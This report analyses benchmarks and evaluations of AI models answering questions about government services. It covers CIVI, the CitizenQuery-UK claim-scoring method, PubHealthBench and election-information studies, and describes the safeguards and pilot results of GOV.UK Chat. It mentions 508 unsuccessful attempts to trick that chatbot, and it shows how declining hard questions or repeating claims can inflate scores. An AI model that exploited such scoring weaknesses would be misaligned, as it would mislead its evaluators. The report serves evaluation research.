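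All ten models searched with Exa, which makes the comparison between them fair. But people use ChatGPT and Gemini with OpenAI's and Google's own search systems, which might find the right page more or less often. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also replaced the models tested with stronger ones, including Gemini 4, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5. The best score of 78.3% is therefore out of date as a measure of what AI can do, and the mix of failures may have changed too.

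After reaching the right website, an agent sometimes still has to search within it for the answer. *SGR-Bench* (2026) requires an agent to choose the right website among specialist data sources and then use that site's search tools to find the answer. Many official answers have to be looked up this way. For example, an election office's website shows a voter's polling place only after the voter enters their address in a form. CIVI leaves such cases out, and ARISE has no label for an agent that opened the right site but never got the form to work.

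These findings support arguments both for and against a separate evaluation. If models can answer nearly all the questions once they have the page, the skill they lack is search, which developers are improving for every subject. But general search tests mostly avoid questions whose answers vary by place, so they can't show when a model retrieves Ontario's rule for someone in Quebec. They would also be unlikely to detect the nine-point drop between federal and local questions.

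### The authoritative hit rate

CIVI has a separate measure of the links in an answer. The authoritative hit rate is the share of an answer's cited links that lead to official government domains:

authoritative hit rate = links to official government domains ÷ all cited links

Suppose an answer about a tax deadline cites the IRS, a state revenue department, an accountant's blog and a Reddit thread. Two of its four links are official, so its rate of official links is 0.5. Another answer cites only the IRS and gets 1. The mean of the two rates is 0.75. Pooling the links would give 0.6, because three of the five are official. Averaging by answer keeps an answer with many links from dominating the result.

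The ten models' mean scores for official links ranged from 0.63 to 0.71. These scores predicted accuracy poorly. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the most questions correctly but was in the lower group for official links, while GPT-5.4 mini ranked seventh on accuracy but was in the upper group.

A link to a government website does not show that the page supports the claim beside it. MyCity's wrong answer about tips linked to a real city page. A page can also be for the wrong state or describe last year's rule, and a test that only checks for a government link would still count it as a hit. The Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* gives a non-government example in which Google's AI summary said there was no record of Yo-Yo Ma's induction into the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but linked to the Hall of Fame's website, which lists him as a member.

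Checking whether sources support an answer means comparing each claim with the cited text. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes how the start-up Oumi did this for Google's AI summaries, using questions from SimpleQA. Of 1,609 summaries from early 2026, 91% had the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the passages they cited. Oumi also compared two versions of Google's system on 158 questions. Correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%.

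Those figures probably make the summaries look worse than they are. Oumi compared claims with the specific passages that Google linked to, so a claim could count as unsupported even if the rest of the page confirmed it. Its own judge model did most of the checking, and Oumi sells tools for building such models. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on how websites get AI systems to cite them, reports another study in which about 11% of 98,020 atomic claims lacked sufficient support, compared with about a third in Oumi's. The systems, questions and methods all differ, so neither figure can be applied to citizen queries, but even at the lower rate, many links would not back up the text.

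### What assistants cite

How often assistants cite governments depends heavily on the question. *Answer Bubbles* (2026) provides a baseline for general searches, using ChatGPT's search, Google's AI summaries and ordinary Google results. *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* (2026) looks at people choosing a doctor, hospital or nursing home, which is partly a public-service question. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) counted 3,481 links in 402 responses from ChatGPT and Google's AI search about elections in Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania.

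| Subject | Share of links to government sources | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General searches | About 7–9%, including other institutions | *Answer Bubbles* |
| Choosing a doctor | 0.3% | *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* |
| Choosing a hospital | 10.4% | *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* |
| Choosing a nursing home | 35.8% | *Understanding AI Provider Recommendations in Local Service Markets* |
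| Elections | 41.5%, state and local government only | States United |

Assistants clearly use official sources more often for government questions. The nursing-home figure is high because Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, publishes a website for comparing homes. Some of the other nursing-home links still led to commercial sites that repackage Medicare's data. When a government publishes little that answers the question, as with choosing a doctor, the model uses marketing and appointment-booking pages instead.

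A list of links that includes a government site is also less useful than being told which site to use. In the States United study, ChatGPT gave an average of 10.2 links per response but mentioned the state's official election website in only 39.4% of responses. The rate was 88.2% for questions about the nearest polling place, which ChatGPT could not identify without an address, and 33.6% for all other questions. For questions about candidates, ChatGPT relied heavily on Wikipedia.

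*Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) describes a larger test in which official links were not associated with better answers. In June 2026, the researchers put 150 ordinary voter questions about ten states to each of six models with web search, and had analysts compare the answers with official sources. The models linked mostly to government websites, but 12% of the English answers were outdated or wrong, and another 16% left out something a voter would need. GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%, although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources, compared with 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where old pages are most likely to mislead, so the error rates may be higher than in the country as a whole.

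By contrast, States United found no factual errors in early 2026, though many lists of candidates were incomplete. Its questions were simpler, such as the date of the general election. The two results are compatible if models now get basic facts right but make mistakes on exceptions and recent changes.

*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports the largest count, 1.57 million citations from seven AI products. Local and regional news made up 17% of them and national news 10.8%. The questions covered candidates, policies and controversies as well as voting rules, so a heavy reliance on newspapers is unsurprising. Only 15% of the official links in Spanish answers led to a page in Spanish, which matters for anyone trying to check an answer in that language.

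### When other sites fill the gap

A model that misses the official page may instead find a site that looks like a good substitute. *How an obscure website became a force in America's election information machine* (Duncan and Schaul, 2026) describes one such site, the Ballot Brief, whose founder used AI agents to compile profiles of thousands of candidates and hoped chatbots would use them. In the reporters' tests, ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers about the election, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%.

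The same reporters asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) reports that many of the errors in more than 3,000 guides came from inaccurate websites that appeared to be partly AI-generated. One guide for Missouri included a nonexistent Senate race. OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to get election information from trusted partners, but their chatbots still made significant errors.

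One remedy is to tell the model which websites to prefer. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested this on an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union. They ran 287 questions with and without a list of preferred domains in the model's instructions. The list raised the share of links to those domains from 12% to only 21%. Links outside the list could still be good sources, but the experiment shows that a model may link mostly to other sites even when told which ones to prefer.

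The stricter option is to restrict the model to approved material. Einarsson and colleagues compared open web search with an archive of about 670 articles that experts had written for the service, and had five social science students with a background in European affairs review the results. The students judged that 91.5% of the web answers addressed the question, compared with 48.5% of the archive answers. But they flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers. When the archive covered a question, its answers were about as accurate as those from the web (89% compared with 85%).

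The Icelandic archive had poor coverage largely because nobody had updated it since 2013. A government website that staff keep current should cover more, but it will still lack answers to some questions. When the archive had nothing relevant, the model usually responded that there was no relevant information.

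## Scoring an answer claim by claim

CitizenQuery-UK, which Majithia and colleagues published in February 2026, tests models on questions about UK government services. Models write their own answers, whereas in CIVI they choose from a list of options. The test splits each answer into atomic claims and checks them against a reference answer. The Open Data Institute has used the results to advise governments on which AI models to choose and how far to trust them. Whether that advice is sound depends on what the score measures.

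### Writing the questions and reference answers

Qwen 2.5 72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, wrote the dataset's 22,066 pairs of questions and reference answers from GOV.UK pages. For each pair, Qwen invented a persona with an age group, education, job, income, level of digital skill and home nation. It then wrote a question this person might ask and answered it using only the text of the page. Models tend to write stiff, formal questions, so the researchers based the questions' style on posts from online forums, mostly Reddit. The average question is 120 characters long, and the average answer is 499 characters, or about 80 words.

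An instruction limited Qwen to questions about "definite information", without words such as "may" or "might". This made the questions easier to mark but less like real ones, and probably excluded many whose answers depend on a missing condition. The tested models also received details of the persona, including the UK nation where the person lived, which real users often leave out.

Majithia and colleagues assume that each reference answer perfectly represents the facts on its page. They refined their instructions after checking a sample, but report no error rate. One of the paper's three sample answers explains how an employer can get help to pay an employee's tax refund. It gives the usual wait as three weeks, then presents a wait of up to 10 days for people who supply bank details as if it were longer. A model that clearly explained how bank details affect the wait might lose marks for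 contradicting the reference. The persona for this question is also under 18, an unlikely age for an employer.

### From an answer to a score

Each answer goes through three steps:

1. A small classifier decides whether the model abstained. Abstentions count towards a separate rate and get no accuracy score.
2. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, splits the answer into atomic claims. The researchers had already split the reference answers in the same way.
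3. The same Llama model acts as judge. It compares each claim with the facts in the reference answer and marks it as supported or unsupported.

The score is F1@K, which the researchers took from SAFE. Let K be the number of facts in the reference, N the number of claims in the model's answer, and S the number of those claims that the judge marks as supported:

- precision = S ÷ N
- recall = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is greater than K
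- F1@K = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)
- verbosity = N − K

Suppose a reference answer about the Sure Start Maternity Grant, a payment towards the costs of having a child, contains 10 facts. A model's answer makes 14 claims, and the judge finds support for 9 of them. Precision is 9 ÷ 14, or 0.64, and recall is 9 ÷ 10, or 0.9. F1@K is therefore 0.75, and verbosity is +4.

A score of 0.75 means that the reference answer supports three-quarters of the claims, not that three-quarters of them are true. The five unsupported claims could be false, or they could be correct statements from a different GOV.UK page. The judge is given only the reference answer, so it can't distinguish between these cases.

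The classifier used in the first step comes from a study of how models respond to harmful requests, and it counts a reply as an abstention if the reply corrects a mistaken assumption without answering the question. This could penalise correct replies. The Sure Start Maternity Grant isn't available in Scotland, but Qwen3 32B gave a pregnant woman the opposite answer, according to the Open Data Institute's news release. If someone in Glasgow asks how to apply for the grant, the right reply is that they can't. The classifier might record that reply as an abstention, so the model would get no credit for it.

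### Results for 11 models

All 11 models answered closed-book. Seven answered 7,355 questions, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 each answered a sample of 500.

| Model | Mean F1@K | Median | Standard deviation | Extra claims | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | +16.6 | 0.38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | +6.7 | 0.16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | +8.4 | 0.71% |
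| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | +6.6 | 0.00% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | +5.4 | 0.80% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | +14.2 | 0.20% |
| o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | +14.0 | 0.20% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | +11.8 | 0.22% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | +7.5 | 0.60% |
| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | +8.5 | 0.40% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | +5.7 | 1.37% |

Majithia and colleagues conclude that models from different companies, including small ones that anyone can download, are close enough in quality for governments to avoid long contracts with one supplier. They think the wide spread of scores threatens trust. They also argue that models say too much and should admit more often that they don't know. In its summary, the Open Data Institute makes this last point more bluntly, saying that "no advice is better than bad advice". Computer Weekly went further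 and reported that popular models were "unable to provide reliable information" about key services, though its article also mentions many correct answers.

The warning about long contracts is reasonable, but the ranking behind it is not very reliable. Llama 3.1 8B came third in a test it also judged, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers. The order also depends on the choice of average. OpenAI's five models take the top five places by median, and Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from first to a tie for sixth.

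OpenAI's models do worse on the mean because a minority of their scores are very low. The published median and interquartile range imply that at least three-quarters of GPT-5.2's answers scored 0.86 or more. If 15% of its answers had scored 0 and the rest 0.96, the mean would be 0.82 and the standard deviation 0.34, close to the actual figures. A score of 0 means the judge found no support for anything in the answer, and it seems unlikely that GPT-5.2 failed so completely on about one question in seven. All five OpenAI models have a standard deviation above 0.3 and no other model does, so a technical fault, such as empty or unreadable answers, may be part of the cause. The paper doesn't report how many answers scored 0.

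The spread is also weak evidence for the Open Data Institute's description of AI models as "inconsistent". The researchers asked each question once under each set of instructions, so the figures show how much scores differ between questions. They would have to repeat the same question, as Full Fact does, to learn whether a model changes its answer.

Low abstention rates are hard to interpret too. A model that knew GOV.UK perfectly would never need to abstain, because every question came from a GOV.UK page that answers it. A low rate is a fault only if the model gives wrong answers instead of abstaining, and F1@K doesn't count wrong answers. The classifier also mistook 0.67% of valid answers for abstentions, and only Kimi K2's abstention rate is clearly higher than that.

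### Too many supported claims

Claude Haiku 4.5's score of 0.87 is hard to reconcile with the length of its answers. Suppose the reference has ten facts, which seems plausible for about 80 words. With 16.6 extra claims, Haiku's answer makes 26.6. If each reference fact supports one claim, precision is 10 ÷ 26.6, or 0.38. Recall is 1, so F1@K is 0.55. To score 0.87, the answer would need about 20 supported claims, twice the number of facts in the reference.

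This calculation is an estimate based on Majithia and colleagues' formula and averages. They don't make it themselves, and they don't publish the average number of reference facts. But a different number of facts would not remove the problem. For Haiku to reach 0.87 with one supported claim per fact, the reference would need about 57 facts, which is far too many for 80 words.

It seems unlikely that a few extremely long answers skewed the average enough to explain the result. At least three-quarters of Haiku's answers scored 0.83 or more. With ten facts and one supported claim per fact, an answer can score that high only if it has about four extra claims or fewer. The remaining quarter would have to average more than 50 extra claims each to bring the overall average to 16.6.

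One possible explanation is repetition. Recall counts the model's supported claims without checking how many different reference facts they cover. An answer that states one fact in ten ways could therefore get full recall against a ten-fact reference, along with perfect precision. Majithia and colleagues write that F1@K penalises redundancy, but the formula rewards repetition of anything the judge accepts. Their human checkers found few overlapping claims, which counts against this explanation, but the researchers also describe Haiku's longest answers as containing tables and repeated or loosely related information. Separate claims can also restate parts of the same fact. For example, "You must register a death within five days" supports both "you must register a death" and "there is a deadline".

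The other explanation is a lenient judge. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models as judges of answers to maths and general reasoning questions. For its three best judges, 60–65% of errors were wrong answers accepted as correct. Llama 3.1 8B is about the same size as the smallest of those three.

*When Citations Mislead?* (2026) provides closer evidence, because it gave models a full court decision and had them check a claim against it. Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger relative of the CitizenQuery-UK judge, wrongly accepted only 4.42% of claims that the decision contradicted, but 48.76% of claims that the decision didn't mention. Most of the other models did far better, with overall accuracy above 90%.

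That kind of error would greatly inflate the scores of long answers. If the CitizenQuery-UK judge accepted 49% of Haiku's 16.6 extra claims, it would count about 18 claims as supported, and the answer would score 0.81. The actual error rate could be much lower, since an 80-word reference is easier to check than a court decision. Majithia and colleagues report only "minor variance" between the judge and people in a sample of 100 outputs from all stages of the process. They give no figure for agreement.

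Even if the judge is lenient, many of the extra claims in Haiku's answers may be true statements that the reference leaves out. If so, they deserve credit, even though the judge has no basis in the reference for giving it. But the same judge could also accept an invented deadline or fee, and the score would not show the error.

### Leaving out the exception

Return to the woman in Glasgow and the ten-fact reference about the Sure Start Maternity Grant. Suppose nine facts explain the amount, who qualifies and how to claim, and the tenth is that the grant isn't available in Scotland. Even with a perfect judge, F1@K would give these scores:

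| Answer | Claims | Supported | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten facts | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| Nine facts, without the Scottish exception | 9 | 9 | 0.95 |
| Nine facts and a false claim that the grant is available in Scotland | 10 | 9 | 0.90 |
| Nine facts, some of them restated, without the exception | 12 | 12 | 1.00 |
| Only that the grant isn't available in Scotland | 1 | 1 | 0.18 |

The only fact she needs counts for 0.05. If the answer restates a few of the other facts, leaving out the exception doesn't lower its score, because it still has more than ten supported claims. The one-sentence answer that would save her a pointless application gets by far the lowest score.

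Other claim-by-claim scores have the same weakness. In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 6,733 questions and had a model remove or falsify the most important fact in each answer. One altered answer called the Native American leader Geronimo Sioux instead of Apache. On questions with a single correct answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% for the original answers and 82.8% after the model removed the key fact. Falsifying the fact lowered the score only to 76.6%.

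A better measure of recall would check whether the answer contains each reference fact, as Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) do in *Beyond Precision*. They criticise recall measures based on a target number of facts, because the right number depends on the question. With their method, restating other facts can't make up for a missing one, so both answers that omit the Scottish exception would have a recall of 0.9.

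Jafari and colleagues also weight each fact by its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. If the Scottish exception has a weight of 1 and the other nine facts have weights of 0.25 each, leaving out the exception lowers recall to 2.25 ÷ 3.25, or 0.69. This score shows the problem more clearly, but it still seems too high for an answer that leads someone to apply for a grant she can't have.

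Wanner and colleagues tried a stricter rule, which flags the whole answer if any vital claim is wrong. On questions with a single answer, it flagged 90% of the falsified answers but also 45% of the originals, though some of those originals may have contained real errors. A similar rule for missing information worked less well, flagging 68% of the answers without the key fact and 54% of the originals.

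Both studies used a language model to decide which facts were important. For public services, a benefits adviser could mark the decisive facts in each reference answer once, and researchers could reuse those marks for every model they test. The judge would then only need to check whether the answer includes those few facts.

### Do shorter answers contain more errors?

The Open Data Institute's news release reports, surprisingly, that factual accuracy dropped when researchers tried "forcing models to be more concise and direct". If this were true, a government that asked its chatbot for short answers would make it less reliable.

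Majithia and colleagues ran the benchmark a second time with three example questions and answers in the prompt, to show models the expected style and format. Each example answer is a paragraph of four long sentences, longer than the average reference answer. One gives advice about water bills in response to a question about unpaid council tax, although the person hadn't asked about water bills.

The prompt with examples, printed in the paper's appendix, includes an instruction to give a "concise, factual response". If the version without examples had the same instruction, only the examples changed between the two runs. Otherwise, the researchers changed two things at once and can't separate their effects.

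The examples had mixed results:

| Model | Change in extra claims | Change in mean F1@K |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −3.41 | −0.045 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.69 | +0.010 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −1.54 | −0.043 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.96 | −0.006 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.75 | −0.010 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.63 | −0.012 |
| GPT-4o | +0.05 | +0.010 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.16 | +0.013 |
| Qwen3 32B | +0.69 | +0.031 |
| o3 | +1.10 | −0.030 |
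| Kimi K2 | +1.85 | +0.054 |

Five of the six models that made fewer claims scored lower, and four of the five that made more claims scored higher. The paper names GPT-5.2 as the model that made more claims and scored lower, but according to its tables that model is o3. GPT-5.2 made fewer claims and scored slightly higher, which makes it the exception to the pattern the researchers describe.

Most of the changes are small, and the average score across the 11 models fell by about 0.003. The changes for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 could easily be due to chance, since each model answered only 500 questions. Haiku still made almost 16 more claims than the reference, so it had not been forced to be concise.

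The drop for Llama 3.1 8B is too large to be chance, but even that may not mean the model made more errors. F1@K can fall when an answer gets shorter, even if the same share of its claims is supported. Against a ten-fact reference, an answer with 12 supported claims out of 15 scores 0.89, while a shorter answer with eight out of ten scores 0.80. In both, 80% of the claims are supported. The shorter answer has fewer unsupported claims but scores lower because it covers less.

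Majithia and colleagues describe the result more carefully than the news release does. They write that models encouraged to generate less information also generate less that GOV.UK supports, which concerns coverage. The Open Data Institute's summary adds that shorter answers bring in information "from across the web". But the models couldn't search, and the judge compared their claims only with a short reference answer, so the test couldn't show whether an unsupported claim came from a forum, came from another GOV.UK page or was made up.

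An earlier version of the project found the opposite effect. *OpenGovCorpus*, a 2025 workshop paper by Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, tested models on about 7,500 question-and-answer pairs from GOV.UK and reported "strong few-shot gains", meaning that examples in the prompt raised scores considerably. It scored answers on how closely they matched the reference in meaning and wording, whether a judge model passed them, and how well they suited the persona. Examples help a model imitate the style of a reference answer, so some of the gain may have come from wording. The data and models also differed, but the contrast is another reason not to base advice about short answers on the later result.

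A direct test would give models the same prompt with and without a limit of, say, 60 words. It would count false claims and missing facts separately, because a shorter answer could easily make fewer false claims but leave out more facts.

### Multiple choice and written answers

PubHealthBench, from the UK Health Security Agency, shows how much the question format and the marking rule can affect a score. Llama 3.3 70B wrote its 8,090 multiple-choice questions, each with seven options, from 687 government documents about public health (Harris, Grayson and colleagues, 2025, *Healthy LLMs?*). The researchers also removed the options from 760 human-reviewed questions and asked models to write their own answers.

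On those 760 questions, every model did far worse without the options:

| Model | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 93% | 59% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 71% |
| o1 | 92% | 74% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87% | 41% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 83% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 19% |

Developers have since replaced these models with stronger ones, so the gap may be smaller today. But the models' ranking, as well as their scores, differed between the two formats. GPT-4.5 came first in multiple choice but fifth in written answers, where it scored 15 points below o1.

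Lucky guesses explain little of the gap, because a random guess has only a one in seven chance of being right. The options probably help in other ways, since a model may recognise the right period for a vaccine, or rule out the wrong ones, even if it could not recall the period unaided. CIVI also offers options, so its best score of 78.3% may overstate how often the same model would write a correct answer.

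The marking rule for written answers was also strict. The judge, GPT-4o mini, received the correct option, the source passage and five related passages. It could pass an answer only if the answer included every key detail and any added details appeared in those passages. One true but unsupported sentence could therefore make an otherwise perfect answer fail. But Harris and colleagues found that most failures involved missing or contradicted guidance, although they used another language model to sort the errors.

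Llama 3.1 8B had a mean F1@K of 0.84 in CitizenQuery-UK, but only 19% of its written answers passed in PubHealthBench. Part of the difference comes from the questions, since much of the health guidance is for doctors and other professionals. On guidance for the public, 38% of Llama's answers passed. The rest could come largely from scoring individual claims in one test and whole answers in the other. If each answer makes ten claims, and each claim independently has an 85% chance of being right, then on average 85% of the claims are right, but only about 20% of the answers are right throughout (0.85^10 ≈ 0.20).

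For someone who acts on the whole answer, the pass rate is often a more useful measure than a claim-by-claim score. o1 was asked how long a care home should keep up heightened surveillance after a scabies outbreak. It answered four weeks, but the guidance recommends 12. A claim-by-claim score would give credit for the rest of the reply, which was sensible, but a manager who followed the advice would have stopped looking for new cases eight weeks early.

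The strict rule has the opposite fault because it gives the same mark to the scabies answer and to one that gets the 12 weeks right but adds a harmless true detail. A more useful rule would fail an answer that contradicts or omits a decisive fact, and record harmless additions separately.

Harris and colleagues checked their judge more thoroughly than the CitizenQuery-UK team did. They inserted known right and wrong options into 10,517 imitation chatbot replies, and the judge marked over 99% of them correctly. Real answers are harder to mark because they mix right and wrong statements. When four judge models marked the real answers, their agreement was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Judges can easily disagree about an answer that is nearly right, and many answers about government services are nearly right.

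### Testing the score with deliberate errors

Researchers can test whether a score detects errors by deliberately adding errors to a correct answer. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) have a model do this in four stages, adding more mistakes each time. In an answer about US Independence Day, the model first changes the date, then the year, and by the last stage writes that the country broke away from Spain. A score that detects errors should fall at every stage.

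In experiments by Gharsallah and colleagues, a method that splits answers into claims and compares them with a reference tracked the damage better than a judge that marked the whole answer at once. This supports the basic design of CitizenQuery-UK. They also describe an earlier study in which judge models missed more than half of the deliberate errors on average, though the models did better when they had a reference answer.

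The CitizenQuery-UK data and code are public, so anyone could run a similar test on them. A researcher could take a few hundred reference answers and make four versions of each: one with a wrong deadline, one without the main exception, one with five true statements added from other GOV.UK pages, and one with five invented statements added. If the invented statements barely lower the score, the judge is too lenient. If removing the exception doesn't change the score, the formula needs to change, and a stronger judge model won't help.

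## How a government chatbot tied to one website is tested

CitizenQuery-UK tests how well models answer questions about GOV.UK content without looking it up. The British government's own assistant, GOV.UK Chat, looks up the guidance before it answers and declines some questions, so its testers also have to check the guidance it finds and how often it gives no answer.

The team behind GOV.UK built the first version of the chatbot in 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and invited 1,000 people to try it. According to *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (Government Digital Service, 2024), the answers were not accurate enough for a government website, and a few contained invented information. The current version uses Anthropic's Claude models.

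### From question to answer

GOV.UK Chat is a retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes its parts, and *GOV.UK Chat* (October 2025), a record published by the UK's technology department (DSIT), gives technical details.

Before anyone asks a question, software filters GOV.UK's 700,000 pages down to about 100,000, removing types of document that are likely to contain personal data or don't suit a chatbot. It then splits the remaining pages at their headings into roughly 700,000 chunks. Each chunk keeps the headings above it, so a sentence about an income limit stays attached to the name of the benefit. The 2023 version worked with whole pages and failed to answer some questions because the page was too long for the model. Whenever a department publishes or updates a page, the publishing system sends the new text to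 the chatbot's index, which should keep old rules out of its answers.

LITRG notes that the index leaves out the manuals published by HMRC, the UK tax authority, so the chatbot can't look up a rule that appears only in them.

The system finds relevant chunks with semantic search, which compares the meaning of a question with that of each chunk. LITRG's question about a "heating payment" can therefore match guidance on the winter fuel payment. The system then re-ranks the results by giving different types of document different weights, so that current guidance can rank above an older document with similar wording.

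Some messages don't need an answer from the guidance. A Claude model sorts messages into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that GOV.UK can answer, and chooses a response for each. Someone who asks for advice should get a pointer to something more useful instead.

For questions that GOV.UK can answer, Claude receives the retrieved chunks, with instructions to use only that text, ignore what it learned in training, and cite the pages it used. A model can still add something from memory despite these instructions, so testers have to check whether Claude did.

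Other checks come before and after this step. Software rejects any question that contains a phone number, email address or card number. Another check looks for attempts to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate reply, and none of the 508 attempts during the two public pilots succeeded. Once Claude has written an answer, another call to a language model checks it for content the chatbot should not produce. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, a page of the developers' documentation, gives personal data, advice on illegal activity and political rhetoric as examples. An answer that fails this check never reaches the user. These checks would probably not catch a wrong tax threshold in a polite, well-written answer.

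Users are therefore the last check on each answer, which comes with links to its source pages and a reminder to check them. In early research, some people thought the answers couldn't be wrong because the information came from GOV.UK, according to the Government Digital Service's *How we're designing GOV.UK Chat* (2024). After the designers rewrote the warnings, just under 80% of research participants understood that the chatbot could be inaccurate.

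### Six criteria

The Service judges the chatbot on six criteria. The last column gives an invented example for each, based on LITRG's question about whether someone with a £33,000 pension has to repay the winter fuel payment.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | The answer follows the text that the search retrieved | It gives an income limit that is not in that text |
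| Relevance and answer rate | The answer addresses the question, and the chatbot handles out-of-scope questions correctly | It explains who qualifies for the payment but not who repays it |
| Factual accuracy | Every fact agrees with GOV.UK | It gives the wrong income limit |
| Factual completeness | The answer includes all necessary details | It doesn't mention that other income counts |
| Reliability | Performance and answers are consistent | It answers yes one day and no the next |
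| Reputational safety | The chatbot avoids inappropriate or inaccurate content | It criticises the minister responsible |

The Service checks facts only against GOV.UK, so even the factual accuracy criterion would miss an error in the guidance itself.

### Automated tests, experts and live monitoring

Automated tests let developers check each change quickly. Developers test parts of the system separately, which helps them locate faults. To test how the system sorts messages, for instance, they use questions labelled with the correct type. To test answers, they pair questions with ideal answers and have a judge model score factual precision, factual recall, relevance and groundedness. The documentation for *govuk-chat-evaluation*, the Service's testing software, mentions Amazon's Nova models as judges. Using Nova to mark Claude's answers avoids the conflict of interest in CitizenQuery-UK,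 where a Llama model marked its own answers.

Content designers and subject experts from several departments also read conversations and mark answers against the criteria. Specialists from the government's AI Security Institute and its Incubator for Artificial Intelligence try to make the chatbot misbehave. Expert marking is slower than automated testing, but experts can notice problems nobody thought to include in the test set.

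Once the chatbot is in public use, live monitoring software flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review. This can reveal a sudden fault after an update, but it can't provide an error rate, because the flagged conversations are not a random sample. The software may also miss a confidently worded wrong answer that looks normal.

### What the pilots found

The Government Digital Service ran two public pilots of GOV.UK Chat, one on the web and one in the GOV.UK app. *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) reports the results.

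| | Web pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers reviewed | 1,084 | Answers to 1,338 in-scope questions |
| Survey responses | 576 | 45 |

The chatbot's accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90% in the latest. It answered 88% of in-scope questions, taking 10.7 seconds on average. In a separate test with 144 people, faster replies made users more satisfied, but the Service prioritized accuracy over speed. It is considering showing the start of an answer while the model writes the rest, which would require redesigning some of the safety checks.

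Assessors count an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards for published GOV.UK content, and the Service says that answers marked inaccurate have often covered only part of the question. The 90% figure therefore reflects completeness as well as accuracy, and many of the other 10% of answers may contain nothing false.

If the 90% comes from the 1,338 questions in the app pilot, the margin of error is less than two percentage points. But the Service doesn't say which questions it used for this figure, or whether the 76% score came from the same kinds of question.

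User satisfaction did not rise with accuracy. In 2023, nearly 70% of 157 survey respondents found the chatbot useful and just under 65% were satisfied. In the app pilot, the figures were 73% and 64%. The pilot's satisfaction figure came from only 45 responses and could easily be off by 14 points, so it may hide a real improvement. Still, an agency that relied on satisfaction scores would have seen little sign that its answers had become more accurate.

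### Answering or declining

A chatbot can raise its accuracy by declining questions it would probably get wrong, so a score of 90% means little without the answer rate. Suppose the 90% applies only to questions that the chatbot answered, and that both rates apply to the same set of questions. The share of in-scope questions that get an accurate answer is then:

0.88 × 0.90 = 0.792, or about 79%

Of 1,000 in-scope questions, 792 get an accurate answer, 88 get an inaccurate or incomplete one, and 120 get none. These figures assume that the accuracy rate covers only answered questions, which is reasonable although the Service doesn't state it. If unanswered questions counted as failures, accuracy on the same questions could not exceed 88%.

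The next table shows what happens if the chatbot becomes more or less cautious. It divides the 1,000 questions into 600 easy ones, which the chatbot gets right 97% of the time, 280 harder ones (75%) and 120 very hard ones (50%). These groups are invented, but the middle row matches the published rates.

| Policy | Accurate | Inaccurate | No answer | Accuracy of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
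| Answer everything | 852 | 148 | 0 | 85% |
| Decline the very hard questions | 792 | 88 | 120 | 90% |
| Decline the harder questions too | 582 | 18 | 400 | 97% |

The most cautious version has the best accuracy score, but it gives 210 fewer people a right answer than the middle policy does, and 70 fewer a wrong one. That is worthwhile only if, compared with no answer, a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That might be true for a question about a visa deadline, but probably not for one about how to renew a driving licence, where most mistakes are easier to fix.

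If the questions and marking were comparable, the published figures show that some of the chatbot's improvement is real. The Service hasn't given an answer rate for the version that scored 76%, but even if that version answered every question, it gave at most 760 accurate answers per 1,000, compared with 792 now. Declining 12% of questions could have raised the 76% score to at most 86%, and only if the chatbot would have got every declined question wrong. The improvement is probably larger than these figures suggest, because the web version left some in-scope questions unanswered.

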